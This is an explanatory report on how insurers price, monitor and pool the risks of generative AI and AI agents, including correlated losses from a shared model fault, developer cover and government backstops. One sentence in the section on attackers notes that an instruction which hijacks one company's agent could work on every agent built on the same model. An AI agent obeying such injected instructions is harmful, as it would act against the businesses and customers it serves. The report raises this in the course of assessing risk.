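The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, published a study of generative AI in October 2025. In it, Jia and colleagues assessed the risk against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner proposed in 1982 for deciding whether a risk is insurable. Five are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society.

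| Criterion | What it requires | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss (actuarial) | Losses happen by chance and insurers can predict their pattern | Hard to judge where nobody systematically checks outputs |
| Maximum possible loss (actuarial) | The worst loss is within insurers' means | Faulty code or long-running failures could cause very large losses |
| Average loss (actuarial) | A typical loss is moderate | Potentially high, for example from regulatory fines |
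| Loss frequency (actuarial) | Losses are common enough to estimate | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry (actuarial) | Insurers know nearly as much as customers | Insurers struggle to verify the risk and how customers manage it |
| Adequate premiums (market) | The price covers the cost and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, which may shut out small businesses |
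| Acceptable limits (market) | Buyers can get enough cover | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy (society) | Cover is consistent with social values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility (society) | The law allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

The study rates each criterion green for minimal challenges, yellow for some challenges and red for a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. All the red ratings are among the five actuarial criteria. In their summary, Jia and colleagues single out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that readers may dispute whether a criterion deserves yellow or red.

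Several companies already insure the risk, so a red rating doesn't mean it is uninsurable. A $1 million limit caps the largest loss from one customer and lowers the average loss, which makes both manageable for a single policy. They become a problem again if one fault leads to claims from many customers at once. Information asymmetry is harder to deal with, because a lower limit doesn't help the insurer tell which customers are careful.

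#### What buyers said they would pay

The study's survey, conducted in February 2025, had 100 respondents in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. All respondents influenced their organization's insurance decisions, already used generative AI at work and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years. The finding that over 90 percent wanted cover therefore applies only to insured users of generative AI. In a separate survey by Munich Re and its subsidiary ERGO, cited by Insurance Business, 63 percent of executives wanted AI insurance.

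Over two-thirds of the Geneva Association's respondents offered to pay at least 10 percent more for insurance that covers generative AI. Jia and colleagues call this result "surprisingly high" in a footnote and treat it with caution. The share was over 70 percent among businesses with more than 50 employees, but below 40 percent among the smallest. More than 60 percent of the medium-sized and large firms also believed that their existing policies already covered generative AI, so some of them may have offered to pay for cover they thought they had.

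Even a sincere offer to pay 10 to 20 percent more might not cover the premium. If the retailer in the example spends $200,000 a year on all its insurance, the increase would be $20,000 to $40,000, but the premium for its agent was $100,000 even at the lower error rate. The insurer and the retailer could agree only on a smaller policy, with a lower limit or a higher retention.

### Underwriters' opinions and questions

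Without past claims to work from, insurers can ask experts to judge how likely and how costly particular losses would be. The Lloyd's Market Association did this in its 2025 survey, which asked how plausible specific loss scenarios were, how large each loss might be and what overall effect it would have. Underwriters gave 94 percent of the 144 responses, according to the association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*.

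The scenarios covered professional indemnity, cyber, product recall and accident insurance. Respondents saw the biggest threat in professional services, according to Cueto in *Underwriters weigh AI loss scenarios in new study*. Their overall concern was moderate, but the association reported that they clearly expected the risk to grow.

The results support paying particular attention to E&O policies, where most of an agent's wrong answers would lead to claims, but they don't provide a price. An underwriter who calls a loss plausible might mean that it would happen to one customer in 50 or one in 5,000, and the premiums for those two rates would differ by a factor of about a hundred. Jia and colleagues also recommend simulations to make up for missing data, but somebody still has to choose the failure rates.

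Underwriters can narrow the range by asking applicants better questions. James McPartland, chair of the Lloyd's Market Association's international professional indemnity committee, said that E&O underwriters must understand how professional firms use generative AI day to day, according to Actuarial Post's *LMA report on AI impact for International E&O market*. In its June 2025 announcement, Testudo named customer service, marketing content and recommendation systems as significant sources of lawsuits, which explains why it asks applicants how they use their model.

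In its study of litigation, Armilla expects risk to concentrate where a system deals with large numbers of consumers or patients, where the law sets damages in advance or prohibits discrimination, and where one decision rule affects thousands of people. More than half of the cases it analyzed included allegations of inadequate testing or deceptive claims about performance. An insurer would therefore have good reason to ask for test records, a list of the models in use, and the rules for approving high-risk uses.

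The answers affect different parts of the premium. The number of conversations and the test results help the insurer estimate how often claims will occur, while what the agent may do without approval helps it estimate how large they will be. If the retailer could show that its agent can quote the warranty but can't grant one, the insurer might lower its estimate of the average payment from $10,000 to $4,000, which would cut the expected loss from $40,000 to $16,000.

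Some applicants won't know the answers to an insurer's questions. Eling and colleagues report that many respondents admitted their organizations didn't understand generative AI risks well, and employees may use AI tools that their managers have never heard of. If a wrong answer makes the application materially false, the insurer may later try to cancel the policy.

### Monitoring agents in use

At a conference panel covered by The Royal Gazette, a Gallagher Re executive named Scarratt asked whether insurers should price AI liability from lawsuits or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Testudo bases its prices on lawsuits, while Armilla combines them with technical tests. Insurers could also monitor an agent while it works, and Jia and colleagues suggest they consider writing continuous monitoring into their policies.

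Monitoring is useful because errors are much more common than claims. In the retailer example, the agent has 200,000 conversations a year, but the insurer sees only four claims if the error rate is low. Suppose the retailer lets reviewers check a random sample of 5,000 conversations. If the agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 conversations, the reviewers should find about five, and the chance of finding none is under 1 percent. If it makes one in 10,000, the chance of finding none is about 61 percent. A sample with no serious errors would therefore be strong evidence against the higher rate, which is what raises the premium from $100,000 to $800,000.

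At three minutes per conversation, the review would take 250 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost $10,000. That is little compared with a $700,000 difference in premium. The insurer could repeat the review after every model update instead of waiting a year for new claims. The sample would also be real customers' questions, which would address Gallagher Re's complaint that evaluations don't reflect real use.

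The insurer would learn less from monitoring about the cost of errors. A log may show that the agent misstated a warranty, but not whether the customer will sue or what a court would award. The insurer would also learn little about a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations, because no single retailer has that many. Insurers could pool their records to study such events, and Jia and colleagues call for industry-wide incident data. But an insurer that has paid to collect good data may prefer to keep it from its competitors.

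Customers may not want to provide the data either. The conversations contain personal information, which the retailer may need permission to share. If someone sues the retailer, their lawyers could also demand the same logs and use the detailed record of the agent's mistakes to argue that the retailer knew about the problem.

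## Losses that strike many policyholders at once

If one retailer's AI agent makes many costly errors in a year, the insurer can pay the claims out of other customers' premiums. That doesn't work when the same fault causes losses for hundreds of customers at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. This risk helps explain why AI policies cover at most about $50 million while, according to CSIS, a single Fortune 500 company can buy billions of dollars of property cover.

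### What correlation does to a pool

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 AI policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It can expect ten claims, costing $10 million. How far the real total might stray from $10 million depends on whether the claims are connected. If each policy has the same variance, s², and every pair of policies has the same correlation, r, then for n policies:

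total variance = n·s²·(1 + (n − 1)r)

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of this variance. When r is 0, a claim on one policy does not change the chance of a claim on another, and when r is 1, either every customer has a claim or none does. The formula adds the variances of the 1,000 policies, then adds r·s² for each policy's link to each of the other 999. That makes 999,000 links, so even a small r has a large effect.

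In this example, the standard deviation of the claims on one policy, s, is about $99,500. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $3.1 million, and the insurer will usually pay between $4 million and $16 million. If the correlation between policies, r, is 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about $32 million, more than three times the expected total of $10 million.

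A correlation of 0.1 could come from a fault that strikes one year in 100. In each of the other 99 years, the insurer would have about seven claims. In the bad year, about a third of its customers would claim, and it would owe $323 million. The long-run average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer could pay about $7 million a year for decades and conclude that it was charging too much.

Insurers need capital to cover unusually bad years. European Union rules, for example, require enough to survive a year so bad that it should happen only once in 200 years. The table applies that standard and assumes that a shared fault occurs one year in 100 in the two correlated cases, and that investors want a 10 percent annual return on their capital.

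| | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $10.4 million | $31.6 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | $19 million | $109 million | $323 million |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $9 million | $99 million | $313 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.9 million | $9.9 million | $31.3 million |
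| Premium per policy, before expenses | $10,900 | $19,900 | $41,300 |

A customer in the last column pays almost four times as much as one in the first for the same chance of the same loss. Most of that premium pays for capital that goes unused nearly every year.

Selling more policies doesn't remove the risk from correlated claims. If claims are independent, the standard deviation of total claims falls to about 3 percent of the expected total with 100,000 policies. If the correlation between claims (r) is 0.1, the standard deviation stays above 300 percent of the expected total however many policies the insurer sells.

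### How one fault could reach unrelated customers

Suppose an AI vendor releases a model version that sometimes miscounts the days before a deadline. A hotel chain's agent starts refusing valid cancellations, a payroll company's agent submits tax forms late, and a retailer's agent rejects returns made on time. The three businesses have nothing in common except the model, so an insurer that had spread its policies across industries and states would have thought their risks unconnected. Even if a different insurer covers each business, one reinsurer may cover all three insurers.

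*AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the risk-modeling company CyberCube, points out that thousands of organizations now depend on a handful of models. They also share the software around the models, including the connectors that give agents access to other programs. An insurer can scan a company from outside and find that it uses Claude, but can't easily find out what for. A questionnaire helps, though the answers soon go out of date.

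Attackers could also cause losses at many companies at once. Laux and colleagues describe a criminal who used AI tools to break into more than 600 Fortinet security devices in at least 55 countries in January and February 2026. The attacker got in by looking for weak passwords on a large scale, not by finding a new flaw. An instruction that hijacks one company's agent might similarly work on every agent built on the same model.

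#### What might limit the damage

Businesses that share a model can still have different losses, because each gives its agent different instructions, tools and permissions, and some check its work. Of the insurer's 1,000 customers, perhaps 40 percent use the faulty version, a quarter of those use it for work involving deadlines, and half of those have no control that catches the error. That would produce 50 claims, far fewer than 323. If such a fault happened one year in 100, r would be only about 0.0025. The insurer would still need to be able to pay about $60 million in a 1-in-200 year, compared with $19 million if the claims were independent.

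These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Still, they suggest that a correlation of 0.1 would require a fault that gets past most customers' controls or affects nearly every task.

An insurer can also spread its customers across models. If the 1,000 customers in the worst case used four unrelated models in equal numbers, one fault would add about 80 claims instead of more than 300, although such faults would happen about four times as often. But the models may be related. Pocock of Gallagher Re warned that developers' efforts to raise benchmark scores could make their models more alike, which "risks erasing useful differentiation between systems", according to Insurance Business.

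Withdrawing a faulty version quickly would help most with errors that build up over time. If the version causes $2 million of damage a day among an insurer's customers, withdrawing it after three days instead of 30 reduces the total from $60 million to $6 million. But somebody has to notice the fault first, which takes hours if the agent deletes a database but may take months if it files a tax form late and nobody notices until the tax office writes.

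Withdrawing a model can also cause losses, because its users lose the service. Laux and colleagues report that Anthropic's Fable 5 was pulled in June 2026 after only three days and did not return until July 1. They call this the first time the US government had directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. A company that had moved its customer service to that model would have needed a substitute immediately.

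### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known recent example of one software fault hitting many businesses is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on July 19, 2024. The update, which didn't involve an AI agent, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

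CyberCube's early estimate of insured losses was $400 million to $1.5 billion. Parametrix, which monitors cloud outages and insures against them, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover 10 to 20 percent of this, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Businesses bore much of the loss themselves because cyber policies commonly pay for lost income only after an outage has lasted several hours, and large companies have high retentions.

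Insurers could afford this. Munich Re put the global cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Claims Journal, so even CyberCube's higher figure is about a tenth of a year's premiums.

A fault in an AI model could cause smaller or larger losses than CrowdStrike's update did. They could be smaller because a model fault would affect each customer differently, while the update had almost the same effect on every computer it crashed. But a crashed computer is obvious and stops doing damage, and an agent with a subtle fault keeps working. A waiting period of several hours also doesn't reduce a liability claim over bad advice.

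CSIS argues that the IT systems of individual organizations limit cyber losses, but that losses from a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build, have no such limit. The CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS itself cites as an example of correlated losses, is hard to reconcile with the claim about cyber losses. Differences in how customers use a model weaken the claim about foundation models.

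A later outage, at a major technology provider in November 2025, was apparently more expensive. Insurance Business reports that it caused estimated losses of $5 billion to $15 billion and that Munich Re cited it as evidence of the risk from shared suppliers. The estimate doesn't separate insured from uninsured losses.

### Published accumulation scenarios

The largest published figure, from the study led by AIUC, is the roughly $100 billion in direct losses that a severe AI event could cause. Rosanes describes this as a risk scenario, not a forecast. The study also includes wider costs in the trillions, but only if insurers withdrew cover and businesses then cut back on AI, so most of that sum would not be claimed on insurance.

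A $100 billion loss would cost an average of $5 billion a year if it happened once in 20 years, but only $200 million a year if it happened once in 500. Insurers would pay only part of the loss. At 10 to 20 percent, the share Parametrix estimated for the CrowdStrike outage, they would owe $10 billion to $20 billion. The attacks of September 11, 2001 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, according to Rosanes, and insurers then restricted terrorism cover until governments intervened.

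CyberCube sells models of cyber catastrophes, but its AI paper gives no loss estimates. Laux and colleagues instead sort AI events into six families, including copyright disputes and failures in the AI supply chain, and provide a blank grid in which insurers can mark how each of their policies would respond. They consider supply-chain failures among the most systemic because one could affect every user of a model at once. The grid could help an insurer add up the E&O, cyber and product claims that a single fault might cause.

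Underwriters in the 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) were most worried about professional services. They rated the overall impact of a product-recall scenario as "minimal" and that of an accident and health scenario as "low". The LMA had told them to assume that the policy covered the loss, so exclusions could make the real cost to insurers lower. But each scenario concerned one line of business, so the ratings don't indicate what a fault affecting several lines would cost.

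Other recent reports describe the danger without measuring it. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* summarizes the reinsurance broker's view that model failures, unlike traditional catastrophes, can spread rapidly across industries and countries, and are difficult to capture with existing methods. Modelers can count the houses on a coast before a hurricane, but they have no comparable record of which businesses use which AI model for what. Araullo reports that Lockton Re and Armilla cite a European Systemic Risk Board study that warns of both shared providers and similar models. Armilla's technology chief, Baiju Devani, said the challenge was when, not whether, AI would create a systemic event. He may be right, but insurers would still need to know how large the event would be.

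### Insurance for AI developers

The risk is most concentrated at the companies that make the models. On October 8, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of "up to $300 million" for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. According to CSIS's account of the report, it drew on people familiar with the policy. Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on intangible assets, told the newspaper that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity (the money that insurers and reinsurers are willing to put at risk) for the makers of frontier models.

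In a later interview, Kalinich said insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Aon earns money by arranging cover, so it has little reason to exaggerate a shortage that prevents it from selling more to a client like OpenAI. But it does have a reason to promote new kinds of AI insurance, and Kalinich co-wrote the AIUC-led study.

In July 2026 a federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which pays authors and publishers about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Insurance of $300 million would have covered a fifth of it. The case didn't involve an agent's mistake, but it shows how modest sums can add up when one company has done the same thing hundreds of thousands of times.

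CSIS wrote that Anthropic had agreed to pay the settlement from its own balance sheet. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance "didn't fully pay" for it, so insurers may have paid part of it.

#### Self-insurance and captives

A company that self-insures sets aside its own money for losses instead of buying insurance. CSIS reports that Anthropic was considering using investors' funds for future settlements. A more formal method is a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to cover its own risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, and Microsoft, Meta and Google already use them for some cyber and platform risks.

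If a developer puts $500 million into a captive and then owes $2 billion, it has to find the other $1.5 billion elsewhere. CSIS therefore calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" and argues that it does nothing to deepen the wider market. That goes slightly too far, because a captive can bring in some outside money by buying reinsurance. But reinsurers worried about accumulation have the same reason to limit this cover as any other cover.

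#### Anthropic's share-offering documents

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). The company also says that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

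Companies list every serious risk they can think of in such documents, partly so that investors can't later complain that nobody warned them. The warning therefore doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is, but it is consistent with what Kalinich said from the broker's side a year earlier.

Sellers also reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities. Under Anthropic's standard indemnity for intellectual property claims, the company could owe $1 billion if copyright owners sued 2,000 customers over Claude's output and each case cost $500,000. Vendors' liability caps leave most other losses with customers, so many customers' insurers would bear most of the losses from a fault that causes bad advice. The developer could bear most of the losses from a fault that causes copyright claims.

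### Exclusions and reinsurance limits

Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions told Reuters, in the August report carried by Claims Journal, that some insurers are discussing exclusions for systemic events, in which one model or platform contributes to losses at many organizations. This would protect the insurer from its worst year and let it keep covering isolated mistakes at a reasonable price. In the earlier example with r at 0.1, excluding the shared fault would bring the premium back toward $10,900 or less.

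But the customer loses cover for the event it can do least to prevent, and it may not know when that has happened. If a hotel reports a $200,000 claim in March, and its insurer learns in June that the same fault affected 600 other businesses, the hotel and the insurer may disagree about whether the claim was ever covered.

Courts can take years to settle such arguments. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck's insurers cited an exclusion for acts of war to contest about $1.4 billion in claims. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the case settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear it, according to CSIS. Courts could find it just as difficult to decide whether hundreds of different agent errors came from one model fault.

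An insurer could instead cap its payments for any one fault. With a cap of $100 million and $323 million in claims, each customer would receive about 31 cents on the dollar. But the insurer can't calculate that share until it knows the total, and some liability claims arrive years later.

Reinsurance transfers only part of this risk to another company. Suppose the insurer pays the first $20 million of losses from one event and its reinsurer pays the next $80 million. In the $323 million year, the insurer still pays $243 million, which is the first $20 million plus everything above $100 million. The reinsurer has its own accumulation risk, because ten insurers with the same contract could claim $800 million from it after one fault. It will therefore limit what it pays, or refuse to cover AI losses in some contracts.

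Trout and colleagues suggest two other sources of money for the most extreme risks. The first is a catastrophe bond, which pays investors high interest, but they lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry, but investors would want a very clear definition of the disaster. The second is a developer mutual, in which the makers of frontier models would insure one another. It would have only a few members. If five developers each contributed $1 billion, it could pay $5 billion, and a single event could use up all of it. Trout and colleagues still think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 for AI agent cover generally, if the industry coordinates.

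### Compulsory insurance

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, similar to the insurance required for nuclear power. According to CSIS, he argues that frontier AI poses a comparable risk of catastrophe and that compulsory insurance would force developers to pay for the safety work it requires.

Requiring developers to buy insurance would guarantee some money for victims even if a developer went bankrupt, and would keep safer developers in the pool. But it wouldn't increase the amount of cover available. If $300 million is close to the most that a developer can buy, a law requiring $10 billion would amount to a ban unless the government or the developers supplied the rest. A $300 million requirement would be easy to meet but would cover little of the loss from a catastrophe.

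Compulsory insurance for developers would pay for few ordinary agent errors unless the law also made developers liable for them, because the business that deploys an agent usually bears the loss. Requiring those businesses to buy insurance, as most states require of drivers, would cover such errors but put the risk of many simultaneous claims back on ordinary insurers.

### The nuclear and terrorism schemes

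The United States has two schemes for losses too large for private insurers. The Price-Anderson Act dates from 1957, when insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) followed the September 11 attacks. The two schemes divide a loss differently. The last column gives the AI version sketched in the AIUC-led study, as CSIS describes it.

| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism | Sketch for AI |
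|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurance of $500 million per site | Each insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the covered lines | About $500 million of private money |
| Second layer | All operators, up to about $158 million per reactor | Government pays 80%, the insurer 20% | An industry pool in the low tens of billions |
| Beyond that | Congress decides | No payment for insured losses above $100 billion a year | Federal government |
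| What activates it | An accident at a licensed site | Certification by the treasury secretary | Not settled |

The nuclear scheme collects its second layer only after an accident. With about 95 reactors, that layer could raise roughly $15 billion. Current law limits the industry's liability and commits Congress to considering further compensation. It doesn't promise an automatic federal payment for accidents at power reactors, although CSIS describes the federal government as standing behind both layers.

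Under TRIA, an insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and a $500 million loss would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $300 million, or $260 million. The government would pay the other $240 million and might later recover some of it through a surcharge on policyholders. The AIUC-led study broadly favors government involvement but warns that TRIA works in practice as a subsidy, and cites evidence that it has made policyholders or insurers less careful. CSIS prefers the nuclear structure because the industry's own money is used first.

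In the study's worst case, a $100 billion loss would use up the $500 million of private cover and the $20 billion pool, leaving $79.5 billion uncovered. The pool would also be harder to fund than the nuclear one because there are only a few frontier developers. Five of them would have to contribute $4 billion each, and the one responsible for the disaster might be unable to pay.

#### Why a model failure is harder to certify

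A nuclear accident happens at a known place, and one federal agency regulates every commercial reactor. CSIS contrasts this with millions of uses of AI across the economy, run by tens of thousands of organizations with no common regulator. A faulty model has no single site, and its errors might begin on different days as customers adopt the new version and continue after the developer fixes the model. Some customers' own bad instructions would also have caused similar mistakes, and somebody would have to separate those claims from the rest.

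Certification can be difficult even when an event has a time and place. The Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism under TRIA. Losses from a model that miscounts days would be harder to certify, because the official would have to determine the cause of thousands of scattered errors while insurers waited to learn who would pay.

Existing schemes cover some digital losses. TRIA can apply to a cyberattack that the US Treasury certifies as terrorism, and in 2018 Britain's Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurance pool founded in 1993, began covering physical damage from cyberterrorism. Both cover only terrorism, so an accidental model fault would not qualify.

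CSIS wants any AI law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be and who certifies them. One possible test would require a documented fault in a specific model version and a minimum total of insured losses within a set period. Developers' records would help identify the version, but proving that the fault caused each loss would also require customers' logs, which many businesses may not have kept.

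CSIS recommends preparing a government backstop but collecting incident data before setting its terms. It argues that if private insurers can cover the losses themselves, the backstop would never be used and would cost nothing. The government would make no direct payments in that case, but a free guarantee could still encourage insurers to take on more customers who depend on the same model. Charging insurers for the guarantee would reduce that incentive, although the government would then have to price a disaster that has never happened, as insurers do now.

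## Whether insurance makes AI safer or slows its use

An insurer can refuse a dangerous risk or try to reduce it. When it charges less for safer systems, requires certain controls and investigates losses, it does part of a regulator's job. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) calls insurance the most powerful institutional lever for governing AI, arguing that an AI system nobody will insure is "commercially unusable". CSIS shares that premise but worries that insurers could slow AI's adoption by simply excluding it. Both predictions assume that insurers strongly influence what businesses do, and the record on that is mixed.

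### How insurance could reduce losses

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" only if less harm occurs with it than would occur under liability, market pressure and self-interest alone. This test is hard to pass because insured customers take less care (moral hazard), and the insurer has to make up for that before it can reduce harm overall.

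Suppose a retailer can prevent $50,000 of losses a year by paying staff $20,000 to approve its AI agent's larger refunds. Without insurance, it would pay for the staff. With a policy that covers four-fifths of those losses, it would be spending $20,000 to avoid $10,000 of its own losses, so it wouldn't hire them. If the insurer takes $25,000 off the premium for customers that have this check, the retailer and the insurer each come out $15,000 ahead.

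The discount only restores the care the retailer would have taken without insurance. To improve on that, an insurer has to correct something that customers would have neglected even if uninsured. The problems Trout suggests include companies too poor to pay for the harm they might cause, overconfident managers, and safety research that a company won't fund because its competitors would benefit too. Besides adjusting its prices, an insurer can inspect its customers, refuse to cover the worst of them, reject claims from those that broke the policy's conditions, pay for research, or lobby for stricter laws.

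Insurance doesn't work well as a way to make AI safer unless companies are liable for the harm their AI causes. Comments on a California policy report, published by the Institute for Law & AI as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), argue that insurance alone won't make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. If a retailer weren't liable for its AI agent's wrong answers, it wouldn't need insurance against them, and no insurer would have a reason to check the agent.

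Lawyers disagree about how much liability is best. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, could make insurance so expensive that the rule hurts the people it is meant to protect. Trout prefers no-fault liability, at least for catastrophes, because insurers would then work on preventing harm instead of arguing about who was careless.

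### Fire codes, crash tests and anesthesia

Fire insurance is the oldest example of insurance making something safer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged owners to build in brick. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbors. The homeowner gets nothing for that added protection, but an insurer that covers most of the street pays fewer claims.

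In 1896 fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, which still writes model safety codes. The codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them, but according to CSIS, governments almost always do. Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and set prices accordingly, so residents pay more for insurance if their town neglects inspections.

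Underwriters Laboratories, the testing body that insurers founded in 1894, also wrote a private standard that became law. The standard, introduced in 1996, covered a circuit breaker that detects dangerous sparking, and the national electrical code required such breakers from 1999. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The comparison doesn't separate the breakers' effect from that of newer wiring and appliances.

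In 1959, car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publicizes their safety ratings. Manufacturers redesign their cars to score better, regulators can then raise the legal minimum, and the institute makes its tests harder. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27 percent lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from the late 1990s, and Trout and colleagues credit much of the drop to changes that the ratings prompted.

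Anesthesia may be the case closest to AI agents, because insurers found the dangerous mistakes by studying claims. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims records, looked for patterns and published safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for those who adopted these practices. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. AI insurers could do the same if, for example, pooled claims showed that most wrong payments came from agents that could change a supplier's bank details without approval.

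Supporters of insurance as regulation chose these examples. Medicine and car design were also improving for other reasons. In most of the examples, insurers acted together through a shared laboratory, rating body or claims database, which is different from one insurer offering a discount. Trout and colleagues accept that insurance does not produce such results by default, since an insurer gains little from paying for research that its rivals can use.

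### What happened in cyber insurance

The strongest evidence against the idea that insurance makes AI safer comes from cyber insurance, the market AI insurers most often cite as their model. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) dates the first stage of cyber insurance from 1997. Insurers had almost no data then. Ty Sagalow of AIG recalled that the company priced a computer outage by comparing it to a fire, and that its estimate of how often outages would happen was "a complete guess".

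Early cyber insurers tried to improve security. AIG took 25 percent off the premium for customers certified by the National Computer Security Association, an arrangement much like the one AIUC now promotes for AI agents. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping customers avoid losses. The business was also very profitable. AIG reportedly sold about $100 million of cover and paid out only 11 percent of premiums in claims.

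Those profits attracted competitors. From about 2007 insurers relied less on inspections and more on questionnaires. Businesses bought from whichever insurer had the shortest questionnaire and required the fewest controls, so an insurer that insisted on an audit would have lost the customer. Woods and Wolff conclude that insurers had little influence on security before a breach in these years, though they helped afterward by negotiating lower fees with specialist response firms.

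ISO gradually added exclusions for electronic data and cyber losses to general liability insurance during the 2000s and 2010s, while a separate market for cyber insurance grew. But for years many other policies still provided "silent cyber" cover, meaning they covered cyber losses without saying so. In July 2019 Lloyd's told its syndicates to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, starting with some lines of insurance in January 2020.

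Then ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, showed how little insurers knew about their customers. AIG's cyber claims rose from 55 percent of premiums in 2019 to 131 percent in 2021, according to regulators' data that Woods and Wolff reproduce. Insurers raised prices sharply.

#### Schwarcz and Wolff's conclusion

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who co-wrote the history, applies the lesson of cyber insurance to AI. According to CSIS's summary, the paper found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements, and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they arguably helped finance the criminals.

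Pricing is central to the study's argument. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), a summary of the study, explains that most cyber insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry because its security is so hard to assess. A questionnaire can establish that a company uses multi-factor authentication, a second login check such as a code sent to a phone, but not that somebody forgot to switch it on for old accounts. Pricing by revenue and industry can keep an insurer solvent, but a company that spends more on security pays the same premium as before, as the retailer in the earlier example would without its $25,000 discount.

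Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same result from AI insurance. Loss data will be scarce and soon out of date, and few insurers have the expertise to examine an AI system. An insurer that pays for a thorough examination will also struggle to compete with one that doesn't. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers.

Trout's 2026 article replies that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require some controls, including multi-factor authentication. The Geneva Association similarly describes cyber insurers as requiring baseline security and providing monitoring and alerts. Trout also argues that even crude premiums help, because they rise with a company's activity and so discourage it from taking on too much risk. This benefit is weaker than the one supporters usually promise, because a premium based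 on revenue gives a retailer no reason to choose an AI agent that makes fewer errors.

The timing also supports the skeptics, because cyber insurers became stricter after they had lost money, while the theory depends on insurers acting before losses occur. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers had agreed on minimum requirements earlier, they might have limited the rise in ransomware. Trout's reply also concedes that some cyber insurers supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, so that nobody would create evidence of negligence. This protected the insurer from paying for a lawsuit but left the customer less able to prevent the next breach.

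### Whether AI insurance could do better

Insurers can't simply reuse the controls they require for cyber risks. In Hinton's report, Erin Kenneally compared 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 with the standard controls for preventing breaches. She judged that the controls would have helped partly in 28 cases and not at all in the other 329. A login check can confirm who is using an agent, but not whether the refund it is about to pay is correct. Public reports are not a random sample, and Kenneally has a commercial interest in the subject. But her explanation fits the agent errors described so far, most of which involved no intruder.

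Insurers have some advantages that early cyber insurers lacked. They can test an AI agent cheaply and repeatedly before selling a policy, and accidental errors, unlike criminals, don't adapt to defenses. Trout and colleagues add that a record of how often a model gives false answers reveals no personal data and doesn't help attackers, so companies should find it easier to share. Schwarcz and Wolff answer that AI changes too fast for old records to be worth much. They see some promise in narrow performance guarantees such as Munich Re's, but not as a way to control wider safety risks.

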